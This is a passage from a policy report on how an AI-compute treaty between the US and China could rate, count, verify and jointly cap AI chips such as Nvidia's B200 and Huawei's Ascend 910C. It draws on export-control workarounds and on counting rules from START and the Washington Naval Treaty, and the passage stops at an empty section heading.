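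Chipmakers have added matrix circuits to ordinary CPUs, and some now reach the thresholds. CSET examined more than 900 AI chip products and found that three Tachyum CPUs and Tesla's D1 chip might need a full licence, while 13 of Intel's Xeon processors appeared to fall into the notification tier. Alibaba's cloud business advertises Xeons as an alternative to AI chips for running models. A treaty that covered only chips "built for AI" would leave out these CPUs.

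CPUs are also harder to rate. Their makers rarely publish the number of operations per second, so an official has to multiply operations per cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed, and choose between the normal and the faster "boost" speed. Under American guidance, chip factories should look for designs that combine high-bandwidth memory with more than 50 billion transistors, but few CPUs use such memory, so this check would miss most of them.

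### How a treaty party differs from an exporter

Nvidia designed the A800 and H20 for customers in a rival country, under its own government's scrutiny. A treaty party would be designing chips for its own use, so three safeguards that worked reasonably well for export controls would be much weaker.

Specification sheets could be less reliable under a treaty than under the US export rules, which use the maker's highest published figure because sellers like to advertise speed. Under a treaty cap, a manufacturer with mainly domestic customers could publish a low figure and give buyers the true one privately. Locks could also be less reliable. Washington could expect Nvidia not to help Chinese customers reactivate an H20, but a treaty party's manufacturer and its data centres would be on the same side. US regulators could also rewrite the export rules alone when a workaround appeared, whereas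 a state that benefited from a workaround in a treaty could refuse to amend the treaty.

Other incentives to design around the metric would be weaker under a treaty than in the export market. Nvidia could sell slower chips to China and full-speed ones to everybody else, so the redesign cost it little. A state would have to use the slower chips in its own data centres. Export thresholds also placed no limit on how many permitted chips a customer could buy, which made splitting attractive. The export record therefore helps identify which technical tricks are possible, but it is a poor guide to how often a treaty party would use each one or how soon its rival would find out.

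### A checklist for a proposed metric

Negotiators can try these tests on paper before they agree to a unit:

1. Ask chip designers for the best chip that stays just below each threshold. Compare it with an unrestricted chip on training and on decode separately.
2. Where a chip has to meet two conditions to be covered, let the designers fail one on purpose, as Nvidia did with the A800.
3. Spend the whole national allowance on the most lopsided chip available, such as the H20, and see which kind of work grows.
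4. Split a chip into four and into ten, then put two dies in one package. The national total should not change.
5. Give the same specification sheet to officials from both countries and check that they calculate the same rating, including for sparse operations and boost clocks.
6. Switch on every disabled circuit and recalculate the total.
7. Relabel the chip as a gaming card or a CPU, and check whether it still counts.
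8. Assume that the maker wrote the specification sheet to get the lowest possible rating, and decide who will measure the chip instead.

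## Agree on a rating for each chip type

A treaty that limits rated throughput doesn't require anyone to measure every chip. The two governments can agree on a number for each model and multiply:

national total = H100s × 1.00 + B200s × 2.28 + Ascend 910Cs × 0.76 + …

With agreed ratings, inspectors only have to count the chips and identify their models. The reference fleets contain 400,000 chips but only two models, so two ratings would cover both fleets. Arms-control treaties have used counting rules like this for a century, and the errors those rules produced could happen here too.

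### How three weapons treaties counted

Nuclear negotiators turned to agreed numbers because satellites can find silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads inside them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation links the counting rules of the 1991 START treaty to the technical difficulty of verification.

The *START Treaty* (U.S. Department of State) counted each existing type of missile as a fixed number of warheads, regardless of how many an individual missile carried. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although it could carry up to 20 of the missiles. A Soviet one counted as eight and could carry up to 16. These numbers applied to the first 150 American and 180 Soviet bombers, so the rule could leave out up to 1,500 American and 1,440 Soviet missiles, nearly the same number for each side even though their aircraft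 differed.

Each side had to exhibit a missile of every type and variant so that the other side's inspectors could compare it with the declared data. Each side also had to show the largest number of cruise missiles each type of bomber could carry. Inspectors could then examine deployed missiles to confirm that none carried more warheads than the number agreed for it.

The 2010 *New START Treaty* counted the warheads on each missile but treated every bomber as carrying one. According to Kristensen (2010), American officials wanted to count real bomber weapons, but Russia would not let inspectors into the storage bunkers at its bases. He estimated that the rule left out about 450 of 2,100 American warheads and 860 of 2,600 Russian ones. Both countries could therefore put more warheads on missiles without exceeding the treaty's limit. The treaty expired in February 2026, according to the Arms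 Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships by weight, which depends on what is aboard, so it defined a "standard displacement" that included crew, weapons, ammunition and stores but excluded fuel and reserve boiler water (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). No ship was ever in that condition (Naval Gazing, 2018), but the definition was a useful compromise. Ships built for long voyages need more fuel, and counting it would have left them less weight for guns and armour. Rating chips by arithmetic alone similarly avoids penalising Ascend chips for the extra power and networking they need.

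Governments declared the displacement and main dimensions of their own new ships, while existing ships kept their national ratings. The treaty did not provide for inspections. Naval Gazing describes extensive cheating, with Japan's Mogami-class cruisers probably the worst case.

### The US rule on H200-class exports

American officials already use a system of declared ratings and sample tests for some chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced a presumption that the bureau would refuse licences for exports to China with case-by-case review, provided the chip was already on sale in the United States and has:

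- a TPP below 21,000
- total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s

Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of 15,824, is well below the first ceiling. AMD's MI325X, the other chip named in the rule, has the same peak arithmetic speed as the MI300X. Its TPP is about 20,900, less than 1 per cent below the first ceiling. Officials seem to have set that ceiling to fit existing products. The B200 exceeds both ceilings.

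The exporter must declare five specifications: TPP, total memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, in-package memory capacity, and peak power at maximum TPP. It must also explain any changes to the model since launch or an earlier shipment. Memory outside the package also counts towards the memory bandwidth ceiling, unless the chip reaches it over an interconnect and the exporter includes that traffic in the interconnect figure. The rule sets no ceiling on interconnect bandwidth, so designers might be able to avoid the memory limit by connecting memory this way.

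An independent laboratory must then check every shipment before it leaves the United States. It may test a representative sample of its choosing from each batch, though the rule sets no sample size. The laboratory confirms that TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity are at or below the declared values, but this check does not cover peak power. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. The bureau can disqualify it at any time, for any reason.

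The total TPP of a chip model exported to China can't exceed half the total shipped to American customers. Every chip of a model has the same TPP, so China can receive at most half as many chips. Exporters also have to certify that the sales won't delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them. The chips may not go to military users, and exporters must describe the buyer's security and customer screening and list certain foreign remote users.

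These criteria still appear to be in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November, and neither its summary nor Morrison Foerster's list of its main changes includes any change to them. The rule does add a threshold for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. They count as providing "significant" computing power above 12 million TPP, about 760 H200s, and linked data centres are counted together.

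Licensing is also in use. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the official overseeing the bureau pressed staff to approve sales faster. In an export system, one government can decide how strictly to apply its own tests, which a treaty partner would not accept.

### From a declaration to a shared register

A treaty could combine the American declaration and sample tests with START's exhibitions and counting rules:

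1. Each government declares every accelerator model it holds. The five American specifications are a good start, but the declaration should add die area, dense speed in each number format, and the number of working and disabled cores.
2. Inspectors choose samples at random from working data centres, because a manufacturer could supply unusually slow ones. If 5 per cent of a model's chips were faster than declared, 59 samples would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.
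3. Laboratories measure the dies, clock speed and working cores, and try to reactivate any disabled cores.
4. A joint commission assigns a rating based on the declared or measured peak, whichever is higher.
5. The owner marks each chip with a unique number and enters its model and location in a shared register. START's limits covered a missile from the moment it left the factory. A similar rule for chips leaving the packaging plant would include those in warehouses.
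6. Manufacturers mark faster and slower variants differently. If inspectors can't tell them apart, all of them receive the highest rating.
7. The commission settles disputes, and a provisional rating applies in the meantime.

Governments need a reason to complete the first step honestly. The treaty could rate any undeclared chip as if it did as much arithmetic per square millimetre as a B200. An undeclared 910C would then count as about 1.9 H100-equivalents instead of 0.76.

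The sixth step follows START's rule for bombers. If one bomber of a type was equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, all bombers of that type counted as equipped unless they were visibly different. Huawei seems to sell the Ascend 950DT in several speed grades, and the fastest does about a quarter more 8-bit arithmetic than the slower chips on sale. If the grades were indistinguishable, all of them would be rated as the fastest, and an owner of the slower chips could keep about a fifth fewer of them.

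START also prevented countries from understating the capacity of some new missiles. A new missile counted as the largest number of warheads in any of its flight tests, but many types also had a minimum based on 40 per cent of the weight they could lift:

minimum warheads = 0.4 × throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest warhead tested, rounded down

A missile that could lift 2,100 kilograms and used 200-kilogram warheads would have counted as carrying at least four, even if its owner had tested it with only one. A compute treaty could similarly rate every chip at no less than 40 per cent of the best 16-bit throughput achieved with the same die area and process. Nvidia's H20 uses the H100's large die but does only 15 per cent as much arithmetic, so it would count as 0.40 H100-equivalents instead of 0.15. This would greatly reduce the incentive to sell a fast chip with most of its arithmetic capacity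 disabled.

### Who should run the tests

Neither government could accept the American laboratory rule if it put the other in charge. With Washington in charge, China would have no right to appoint the testers or attend the tests, and Washington could disqualify a laboratory whose results it disliked.

The treaty should use two laboratories, one in each country, with staff from both governments present at every test. Each laboratory would receive randomly chosen samples of every chip model. If their results agreed within 2 per cent, the commission would use the average. Otherwise, a laboratory in a third country would repeat the test, and its result would become final after 90 days unless both governments agreed on another number. Even a small disagreement can matter. Under a ceiling of 228,000 H100-equivalents, the 4 per cent gap between the two published estimates of the 910C's peak changes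 the number of 910Cs allowed by about 11,000.

In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a technical body under a joint US–China council coordinates verification. The same body could oversee the laboratories, but it would need the third-country procedure, because either government could otherwise block a rating indefinitely. Under START, until the parties in the treaty's commission agreed on how to count a fundamentally new missile design, each missile counted by default as carrying the largest number of warheads used in its flight tests.

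Handing over samples would reveal few secrets about chips already on the open market. Outside firms have taken apart 910Cs without Huawei's help. A chip that a company builds only for its own data centres is more sensitive, so the owner could instead exhibit it on its own territory, as START required for missiles, and let the other side's inspectors make the measurements there.

### Peak or test, chip or system

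Peak ratings are harder to manipulate than benchmark scores, but a laboratory can't confirm a peak just by running a benchmark. The H100 reaches only 700 to 750 teraFLOP/s on large matrix multiplications. If Nvidia had declared its peak as 760 instead of 989, those tests would not have exposed the 23 per cent understatement. Laboratories should calculate the peak from the hardware:

peak = cores × operations per core per cycle × cycles per second

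The H100's peak is 132 × 4,096 × 1.83 billion, or 989 teraFLOP/s. A benchmark is still a useful check, because any result above the declared peak proves the declaration wrong.

It is better to rate each chip than each whole system, and to use the number of slots only to check the declared total. Rating whole systems would make counting easier, because inspectors could count 781 Ascend supernodes instead of 300,000 chips, but operators can leave slots empty, replace chips or connect servers differently. START dealt with a similar problem by assuming that every deployed launcher contained a missile. The State Department's *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* notes that New START dropped this approach. If a quarter of a site's slots were empty, inspectors who assumed that every slot was full would overstate its capacity by a third.

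Rounding can also favour one side. If the treaty rounded ratings up to one decimal place, the B200 would rise from 2.28 to 2.3 and the 910C from 0.76 to 0.8. Under a ceiling of 228,000, the United States would lose about 900 of its 100,000 B200s, while China would lose 15,000 of its 300,000 910Cs. Rounding down would favour China. Three significant figures would keep the error below about half a per cent for both chips.

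### What an Ascend discount would change

The table caps each country at 228,000 H100-equivalents, about the size of one reference fleet. Each row assumes that a country owns only the chip in that row. The discounts are included because a 910C may deliver a smaller share of its peak performance on real work than Nvidia's chips do.

| Chip | Rating | Chips permitted | Their 16-bit peak (exaFLOP/s) |
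|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.00 | 228,000 | 225 |
| B200 | 2.28 | 100,000 | 225 |
| 910C, no discount | 0.76 | 300,000 | 226 |
| 910C, 10% discount | 0.684 | 333,000 | 251 |
| 910C, 20% discount | 0.608 | 375,000 | 282 |
| 910C, 30% discount | 0.532 | 429,000 | 322 |

The number of permitted chips rises faster than the discount, because it is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − discount). A 10 per cent discount adds 11 per cent more chips, and a 30 per cent discount adds 43 per cent. Negotiators who settled on 20 per cent, halfway between the two discounts, would therefore give China slightly fewer chips than the average of the two totals.

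One advantage of discounting the 910C over raising China's ceiling is that the discount applies only to that chip, whoever owns it. China could fill a higher ceiling with Nvidia chips unless the treaty reserved the extra room. If China already had 60,000 H200s, they would still use 60,000 H100-equivalents of its allowance. The remaining 168,000 would cover 221,000 910Cs without a discount, or 276,000 with a 20 per cent discount.

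### Improvements after a chip has its rating

Once a chip model has a rating, its manufacturer gains from making it faster without changing the rating. START prevented the equivalent for missiles by banning both sides from testing or deploying a missile with more warheads than the number agreed for its type. Neither side could raise that number later, so a missile with more warheads had to be a new type. A compute treaty could likewise treat any version with higher peak performance as a new model, and inspectors could test new samples each year to look for unreported changes.

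The rating would need some tolerance, because small manufacturing changes are common. The Washington treaty banned most changes to guns and side armour, but it let navies add up to 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack to each existing capital ship, about 9 per cent of the weight of the American battleship *Maryland*. For chips, 9 per cent would be too generous, because it would let the owner of the Nvidia fleet gain the equivalent of 9,000 B200s. A limit of 1 or 2 per cent would cover minor revisions.

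A rating based on arithmetic also misses improvements to memory. The H200's memory bandwidth is 4.8 TB/s, compared with the H100's 3.3, but both chips would count as 1.00. Declaring memory specifications would at least reveal such a change.

Software improvements are a problem mainly for discounted ratings. If Huawei's engineers closed the utilisation gap with Nvidia, the 375,000 910Cs permitted under a 20 per cent discount would deliver 25 per cent more compute than the American fleet. Any discount should therefore have an expiry date.

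Even with these weaknesses, type ratings suit chips better than they suited bombers. A bomber that counted as one weapon under New START could carry as many as 20, with the extra weapons hidden in a bunker. Chips of the same model and speed grade, however, have almost the same peak performance. Each laboratory would need to test only 590 chips, 59 from each of ten models, rather than all 400,000 in the two reference fleets.

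## Combine limits so that one dimension cannot replace another

A cap on one quantity leaves a state free to buy more of another. If a treaty capped only arithmetic, for example, the United States could replace its B200s with chips like the H20 and get 7.6 times as much memory bandwidth. A treaty can reduce this substitution by limiting several quantities together. Each added limit also shifts the balance between the reference fleets, because they have equal peak arithmetic but different memory, links and power.

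### What can replace what

A developer short of memory capacity can replace it with arithmetic by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. *Scaling Intelligence*, a simulation study from Intel (Tithi, Abuhatzera and colleagues, 2025), reports that this adds about 30 per cent to the total time. Memory capacity can in turn replace interconnect. In the same simulations, a 1.8-trillion-parameter model had to be split so finely across chips with 80 GB of memory that communication between the pieces took 79 per cent of the running time, compared with 1.6 per cent on chips with 640 GB.

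Fast links and extra chips can replace fast memory, though less efficiently. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) modelled a 405-billion-parameter model running on chips similar to Nvidia's Blackwell. Eight chips gave a single user 86 tokens a second and 128 chips gave 776, about nine times the speed for sixteen times the hardware.

Arithmetic cannot replace memory bandwidth within a single task. Davies and colleagues calculate the time to generate a token as:

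time per token = max(arithmetic time, memory time) + delays between chips

When a chip takes longer to read data from memory than to do the arithmetic, faster arithmetic makes no difference. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, calculate that eight H100s serving DeepSeek-R1 at 620 tokens a second use 0.6 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed. Memory bandwidth can't fully replace memory capacity either. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) points out that a chip can use its full bandwidth only if its memory holds all the data the task needs. Otherwise it has to fetch some over a slower link.

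Developers can make up for almost any hardware shortfall in training by taking longer, since half as many chips can usually finish a run in about twice the time. This doesn't work when a user is waiting for an answer.

If a treaty slows training by limiting arithmetic, a government could also shift to running its existing models, buying bandwidth to run them faster or on longer problems. Bandwidth would then partly replace arithmetic for the country, even though it can't do so inside a chip.

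### Separate ceilings

The simplest combination is a set of ceilings, none of which a country may exceed. Suppose the treaty took its ceilings from the Nvidia fleet: 225 exaFLOP/s of arithmetic, 800 petabytes a second of memory bandwidth and 19.2 petabytes of memory capacity. The United States would reach all three with its 100,000 B200s. China would reach the memory capacity ceiling at 150,000 Ascend 910Cs, with half of its arithmetic allowance and 40 per cent of its bandwidth allowance unused. For China, the treaty would have the same effect as a cap on memory capacity alone.

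Negotiators could instead set each ceiling at the higher of the two fleets' totals, which gives 226 exaFLOP/s, 960 petabytes a second and 38.4 petabytes. Both sides could then keep their fleets. The table shows what each country could have if it owned only one model of chip.

| Chip | Number permitted | Ceiling reached first | Their 16-bit peak (exaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 100,000 | Arithmetic | 226 |
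| Nvidia H200 | 200,000 | Bandwidth | 198 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 46,800–50,000 | Bandwidth | 187–200 |
| Ascend 910C | 300,000 | All three | 226 |
| Ascend 950PR | 343,000 | Capacity | 146 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Bandwidth | 102 |

The figures for Rubin are ranges because Nvidia rates the chip's memory bandwidth at 19.2 TB/s, while SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* gives 20.5.

These ceilings would discourage some useful designs. If China replaced its 910Cs with 950DTs, it would lose more than half of its peak arithmetic. Mixing in 950PRs would help, because they have much less bandwidth than 950DTs. But even the best mix, about 171,000 of the 950DT and 196,000 of the 950PR, would have a peak of only 156 exaFLOP/s.

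The United States' B200s would use half of the capacity allowance and five-sixths of the bandwidth allowance, which leaves room to move to Nvidia's B300. Blablová and Rahman list the B300 at 2,500 teraFLOP/s and 288 GB, so about 90,000 B300s would match the total arithmetic throughput of the B200s and have 35 per cent more total memory.

### Triggers

A trigger decides whether a chip or cluster falls under the rules. A trigger is safer if it applies when any one threshold is exceeded, as in the compute-or-memory test for clusters drafted by Scher and colleagues, than if it applies only when all are. The 2022 American rule covered only chips that exceeded every threshold, so Nvidia avoided it by cutting link speed alone. The January 2026 rule on H200-class exports does not have this weakness, because a chip must be below both of its ceilings to qualify for the easier review.

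A third kind adds a threshold for the sum. In 2025, Intel told Chinese customers that it would need a licence to export chips that met any of three conditions, according to a Financial Times story summarised by investingLive:

- memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more
- input-output bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s or more
- a combined total of 1,700 GB/s or more

The last condition limits a chip with 1,399 GB/s of memory bandwidth to about 300 GB/s of input-output bandwidth. Without it, a designer could stay just below the other two thresholds and reach almost 2,500 GB/s in total. None of the three conditions limits the number of chips, so a treaty could use them to decide which chips to count but would still need a cap on the total number of those chips.

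### A weighted score

A treaty could also combine the quantities into one number:

S = (C ÷ C₀)^a × (B ÷ B₀)^b × (M ÷ M₀)^c, where a + b + c = 1

C, B and M are a country's total peak arithmetic, memory bandwidth and memory capacity. C₀, B₀ and M₀ are the same totals for a base fleet. The base here is the Nvidia fleet, so it scores exactly 1. The exponents a, b and c are weights that add up to 1, so a country that doubles its whole fleet doubles its score.

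The Ascend fleet has 1.003 times the base arithmetic, 1.2 times the bandwidth and 2 times the capacity. Its score depends on the weights:

- Equal weights on arithmetic and bandwidth: 1.003^½ × 1.2^½ = 1.10
- Equal thirds on all three: 1.003^⅓ × 1.2^⅓ × 2^⅓ = 1.34

If the limit were 1, China could keep about 273,000 of its 300,000 chips under the first set of weights and 224,000 under the second.

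The weights also determine how much bandwidth a country can add by giving up arithmetic. For small changes, cutting arithmetic by 1 per cent allows a ÷ b per cent more bandwidth, so a heavier weight on arithmetic allows a larger increase. Halving arithmetic allows twice the bandwidth if the weights are equal, but eight times the bandwidth if they are ¾ on arithmetic and ¼ on bandwidth.

A weighted score reduces substitution but doesn't prevent it. If the score weighted arithmetic and bandwidth equally, the United States could replace its B200s with 551,000 H20s and have 2.8 times as much bandwidth. The higher set of separate ceilings would limit the country to 1.2 times as much.

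The treaty should calculate the score from national totals, because scoring each chip separately and adding up the results would undercount specialised hardware. SemiAnalysis describes an Nvidia rack design that combines 72 Rubin chips with 144 Rubin CPX chips. A CPX has 60 per cent of a Rubin's 4-bit arithmetic but only a tenth of its memory bandwidth. With equal weights on the two quantities, the rack counts as 107 Rubins if officials score each chip separately and 117 if they score the totals. Scoring by chip would also undercount Huawei's Ascend 950, which is divided into prefill and decode versions, though by less.

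Multiplying the ratios gives odd results for chips that almost lack one quantity. The Groq LPU, an American inference chip, keeps all its memory on the die and has only 0.23 GB, but *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts its bandwidth at roughly 80 TB/s, ten times a B200's. Skymizer's HTX-301, the product that Yuan and Long's paper promotes, is at the other extreme. Its eight-chip card has 512 GB of ordinary DDR5 memory and very little arithmetic capacity. The table gives every value relative to one B200, and the last column averages the three ratios instead of multiplying them.

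| | Arithmetic | Bandwidth | Capacity | Product, arithmetic and bandwidth | Product, equal thirds | Sum, equal thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Groq LPU | 0.08 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 3.36 |
| HTX-301 card | 0.01 | 0.10 | 2.67 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.93 |

Adding capacity to the product cuts the LPU's count from 0.91 to 0.10. If the treaty counted only memory outside the processor die, a fleet of only LPUs would have zero capacity and therefore a score of zero, so a country could own any number of them. This is a current problem because NVIDIA now includes a newer version, the Groq 3 LPU, in its Vera Rubin platform.

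A weighted sum avoids the zero but overcounts the HTX-301 card, which has about 1 per cent of a B200's arithmetic capacity but would count as almost a whole B200. The sum also depends on the choice of base. With three equal weights, the Ascend fleet counts as 1.40 Nvidia fleets if the Nvidia fleet is the base and 1.29 if the Ascend fleet is. The product gives 1.34 either way, so the parties would not have to agree on a base.

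### Evidence for the weights

The weights should reflect how much each quantity speeds up real work. If multiplying a quantity by k makes a job run g times as fast, the implied exponent is log g ÷ log k. We can try this for training because Tithi and colleagues simulated chips with eight times the arithmetic and, separately, sixteen times the memory bandwidth. The last two columns of the table show the exponents scaled to add up to 1 and applied to the Ascend fleet.

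| Model trained | Speed-up from 8× arithmetic | Speed-up from 16× bandwidth | Weights (arithmetic, bandwidth) | Ascend fleet's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 trillion parameters, mixture of experts | 1.66 | 4.2 | 0.32, 0.68 | 1.13 |
| 29 trillion parameters, mixture of experts | 1.93 | 3.24 | 0.43, 0.57 | 1.11 |
| 175 billion parameters, dense | 2.73 | 2.63 | 0.58, 0.42 | 1.08 |

These weights probably overstate the value of bandwidth. The bandwidth test started from a chip with 4.6 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits and only 3 TB/s, or about 1,500 operations per byte, compared with 281 for the B200. A chip with so little bandwidth relative to its compute gains a lot from having more. The simulator's results were within about 10 per cent of real runs, but all those runs used Nvidia chips.

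By contrast, another simulation study, *Comprehensive Performance Modeling and System Design Insights for Foundation Models* (Subramanian, Rrapaj and colleagues, 2024), found that training large language models depends less on memory capacity and bandwidth, and that the network matters mainly at the scale of pretraining. On that evidence, a treaty about training should give most of the weight to arithmetic. For generating text, nearly all the weight should go to memory bandwidth. *SLIM* (2026), a performance model for inference, attributes the limit on throughput with long contexts to saturated memory bandwidth.

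The general idea of combining metrics has better support. Ning and Wentzlaff found that combined metrics could narrow the spread of performance among chip designs by a factor of up to 42.4 compared with using peak arithmetic alone. But specification sheets may not contain enough information to predict performance precisely. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026), which checks its predictions against the H100 and GB300, needs measured values for cache bandwidth, communication delays and the host processor's time per step, as well as specifications.

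This is thin evidence for a treaty formula, and none of it compares Nvidia and Ascend chips. A useful first experiment would run the same jobs on H100s and H200s, which, IFP notes, differ only in memory. The H200 has 1.45 times the bandwidth. If a job ran 20 per cent faster on the H200 and did not need its extra memory capacity, the implied exponent for bandwidth would be log 1.2 ÷ log 1.45, or about 0.49. Both countries could obtain the chips and repeat the test, though they would still have to agree on which jobs to run.

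### Bargaining and verification

For the reference fleets, the choice between arithmetic and bandwidth matters less than you might expect from the argument over evidence. The Ascend fleet scores 1.00 if all the weight is on arithmetic and 1.20 if it is all on bandwidth. Memory capacity is more contentious, because every tenth of the weight moved from arithmetic to capacity raises the Ascend fleet's score by about 7 per cent. The United States would therefore want capacity in the formula, and China would want it left out.

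China's position might change with its supply of memory. Epoch AI expects the gap in memory supply to narrow through 2030, leaving the weaker performance of Huawei's chips as the bottleneck. If China has too little memory to reach a treaty's memory limit today, that limit could still become its tightest one later, so Chinese negotiators would be unwise to assume that accepting it gives up nothing.

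Limits on memory would require little extra inspection, because laboratories would already be testing samples of each chip. Limits on links or training operations would require much more. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of training compliance among the mechanisms that do not yet meet the standard governance requires.

A combined score does reduce the effect of measurement errors. If a laboratory overstates a chip's bandwidth by 10 per cent, a score that weights three measures equally rises by only 3 per cent. If a country has already reached a separate bandwidth ceiling, the same error would mean it has to give up 9 per cent of its chips.

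Even so, separate ceilings of 226 exaFLOP/s on arithmetic and 960 petabytes a second on bandwidth look more practical than a score. They would let both sides keep their reference fleets, prevent most of the swap to H20s and require no weights. The main drawback is that China could still own only 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, so it would have reason to ask for a higher bandwidth ceiling.

### Pairing chip ratings with power or die area

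A treaty could also pair chip ratings with a different kind of quantity, such as facility power. Capping both would be as unfair as capping power alone, because the Nvidia fleet needs 181 MW in Blackwell racks and China could run only 116,000 of its 910Cs on that much power. Power works better without a cap, as a check on the declared ratings.

Suppose China introduced a chip identical to the 910C but declared it at 376 teraFLOP/s, half its true peak. It could then own 600,000 of them under the arithmetic ceiling. In supernodes like Huawei's current ones, they would appear to deliver 0.24 teraFLOP/s per watt, half as much as the 910C. That would look odd, but it wouldn't prove that China had understated the peak, because Huawei's air-cooled Ascend 950DT server is rated at 0.23.

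Die area would be a better check on this particular lie, because the chip would appear to deliver only 0.28 teraFLOP/s per square millimetre, about half the Ascend 950's figure.

Inspectors can't find extra chips of a correctly rated model by measuring die area, because every sample would look normal. Power meters can detect the chips unless they stay switched off, since another 60,000 910Cs hidden at declared sites would draw up to 94 MW.

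## Keep the metric valid as chips change

Ceilings and ratings that suit the B200 and the Ascend 910C may not suit their successors. Export-control officials have already had this problem with ordinary computers. The United States and its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate export controls, used one performance formula for more than a decade. They replaced it in 2006 and have since had to raise the threshold under the new formula many times over.

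### How an earlier computing metric wore out

The first formula was Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. In outline:

CTP = sum over all processors of (operations per second × word-length factor × discount for linking processors)

word-length factor = 1/3 + bits ÷ 96

The formula counted a 64-bit operation as 1 and a 16-bit operation as 0.5. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) explained that this had stopped working because cheap microprocessors had gained multimedia instructions that do many short operations at once. Counting these overstated a machine's value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. The formula also failed to separate clusters of off-the-shelf processors from vector supercomputers, specialised machines that process long rows of numbers together and mattered more for national security.

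The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), is measured in weighted teraFLOP/s (WT) and counts only 64-bit arithmetic:

APP = 0.9 × peak of vector processors + 0.3 × peak of other processors

The weights roughly reflect how well the two kinds of machine performed on real applications, so APP discounts peak performance to account for delivered throughput, much as a discounted Ascend rating would. Officials also considered counting processors or adding memory and interconnect bandwidth to the formula, but rejected these ideas because they were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

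The threshold started at 0.75 WT, partly because China already had commodity clusters of that capacity. By 2021 it was 29 WT, and large database servers for banks and hospitals were about to exceed it. The Wassenaar states therefore agreed to raise it to 70 WT, expecting that to allow for a few years' growth, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). The threshold had risen 93-fold in 17 years, doubling about every 2.6 years. An export threshold has to rise as ordinary machines improve because it is meant to separate special machines from ordinary ones. Raising a treaty ceiling whenever chips improved would defeat its purpose, which is to limit total compute.

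In 2006, APP fixed the problem of short operations inflating the ratings of scientific computers by excluding those operations. But they now matter most for AI, so APP would be useless for AI chips. Tom's Hardware lists no format wider than 32 bits for the 910C. If that list is complete, all 300,000 accelerators in the Ascend fleet would have an APP of zero. The formula that APP replaced would do little better. With its word-length factor, it would rate Nvidia's Rubin 6.6 times as high in 4-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit.

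### Rubin against the Ascend 950 and 960

The table shows how many Huawei chips match one Nvidia chip on each measure. The Ascend 950 figures are for the versions on sale, and the 960 figures come from plans that ServerNews reported in September 2026. Those plans give no rates above 8-bit precision, so the table uses an assumed 16-bit rate for the 960 of half its 8-bit rate, which is close to the ratio on the 950.

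| Measure | 910Cs per B200 | 950PRs per Rubin | 950DTs per Rubin | 960PRs per Rubin | 960DTs per Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit throughput | 3.0 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 4.0 (assumed) | 4.0 (assumed) |
| 8-bit throughput | 3.3 | 21.8 | 21.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 4-bit throughput | no 4-bit on the 910C | 22.4 | 22.4 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| Memory capacity | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.5 | 13.7 | 4.8 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
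| Interconnect bandwidth | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The B200 and the 910C differ by a factor of 1.5 to 3.3 on every measure, so a poor choice of unit does limited harm. Between Rubin and the 950DT, the range widens to 1.8 to 22. The gap in low-precision arithmetic grew most, while the gap in interconnect bandwidth shrank. The 960DT would reverse much of this change and match Rubin's memory capacity.

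China would need about 941,000 of its new Ascend 950DTs to match the 16-bit peak of 100,000 new American Rubins, which is 400 exaFLOP/s. The Chinese fleet would then have twice the memory bandwidth and three times the memory, but the American fleet would have 2.4 times the 4-bit throughput. Each government could use these figures to argue that equal 16-bit throughput had become unfair to it.

Rubin is also the clearest case of a chip whose speed improves far more at 4 bits than at 16. It is 1.8 times as fast as the B200 in 16-bit arithmetic and 3.5 times as fast in 4-bit. Under a cap of 225 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits, the United States could replace its 100,000 B200s with 56,250 Rubins. Its 16-bit total would stay the same, but its 4-bit throughput would rise from 1,000 to almost 2,000 exaFLOP/s.

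Rating each chip by its highest TPP in any dense format would close this gap. The B200 would count as 40,000 and Rubin as 140,000, so 28,600 Rubins would use up the same allowance. American negotiators would object that those Rubins have a 16-bit peak of only 114 exaFLOP/s, half the original fleet's, which is a loss for any developer who still trains in 16 bits. The rule would also affect China. The 960PR has the same 8-bit rate as the 960DT but twice the 4-bit rate, so its TPP would be 32,000, compared with 16,000 for the 960DT.

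### Huawei's roadmap revision

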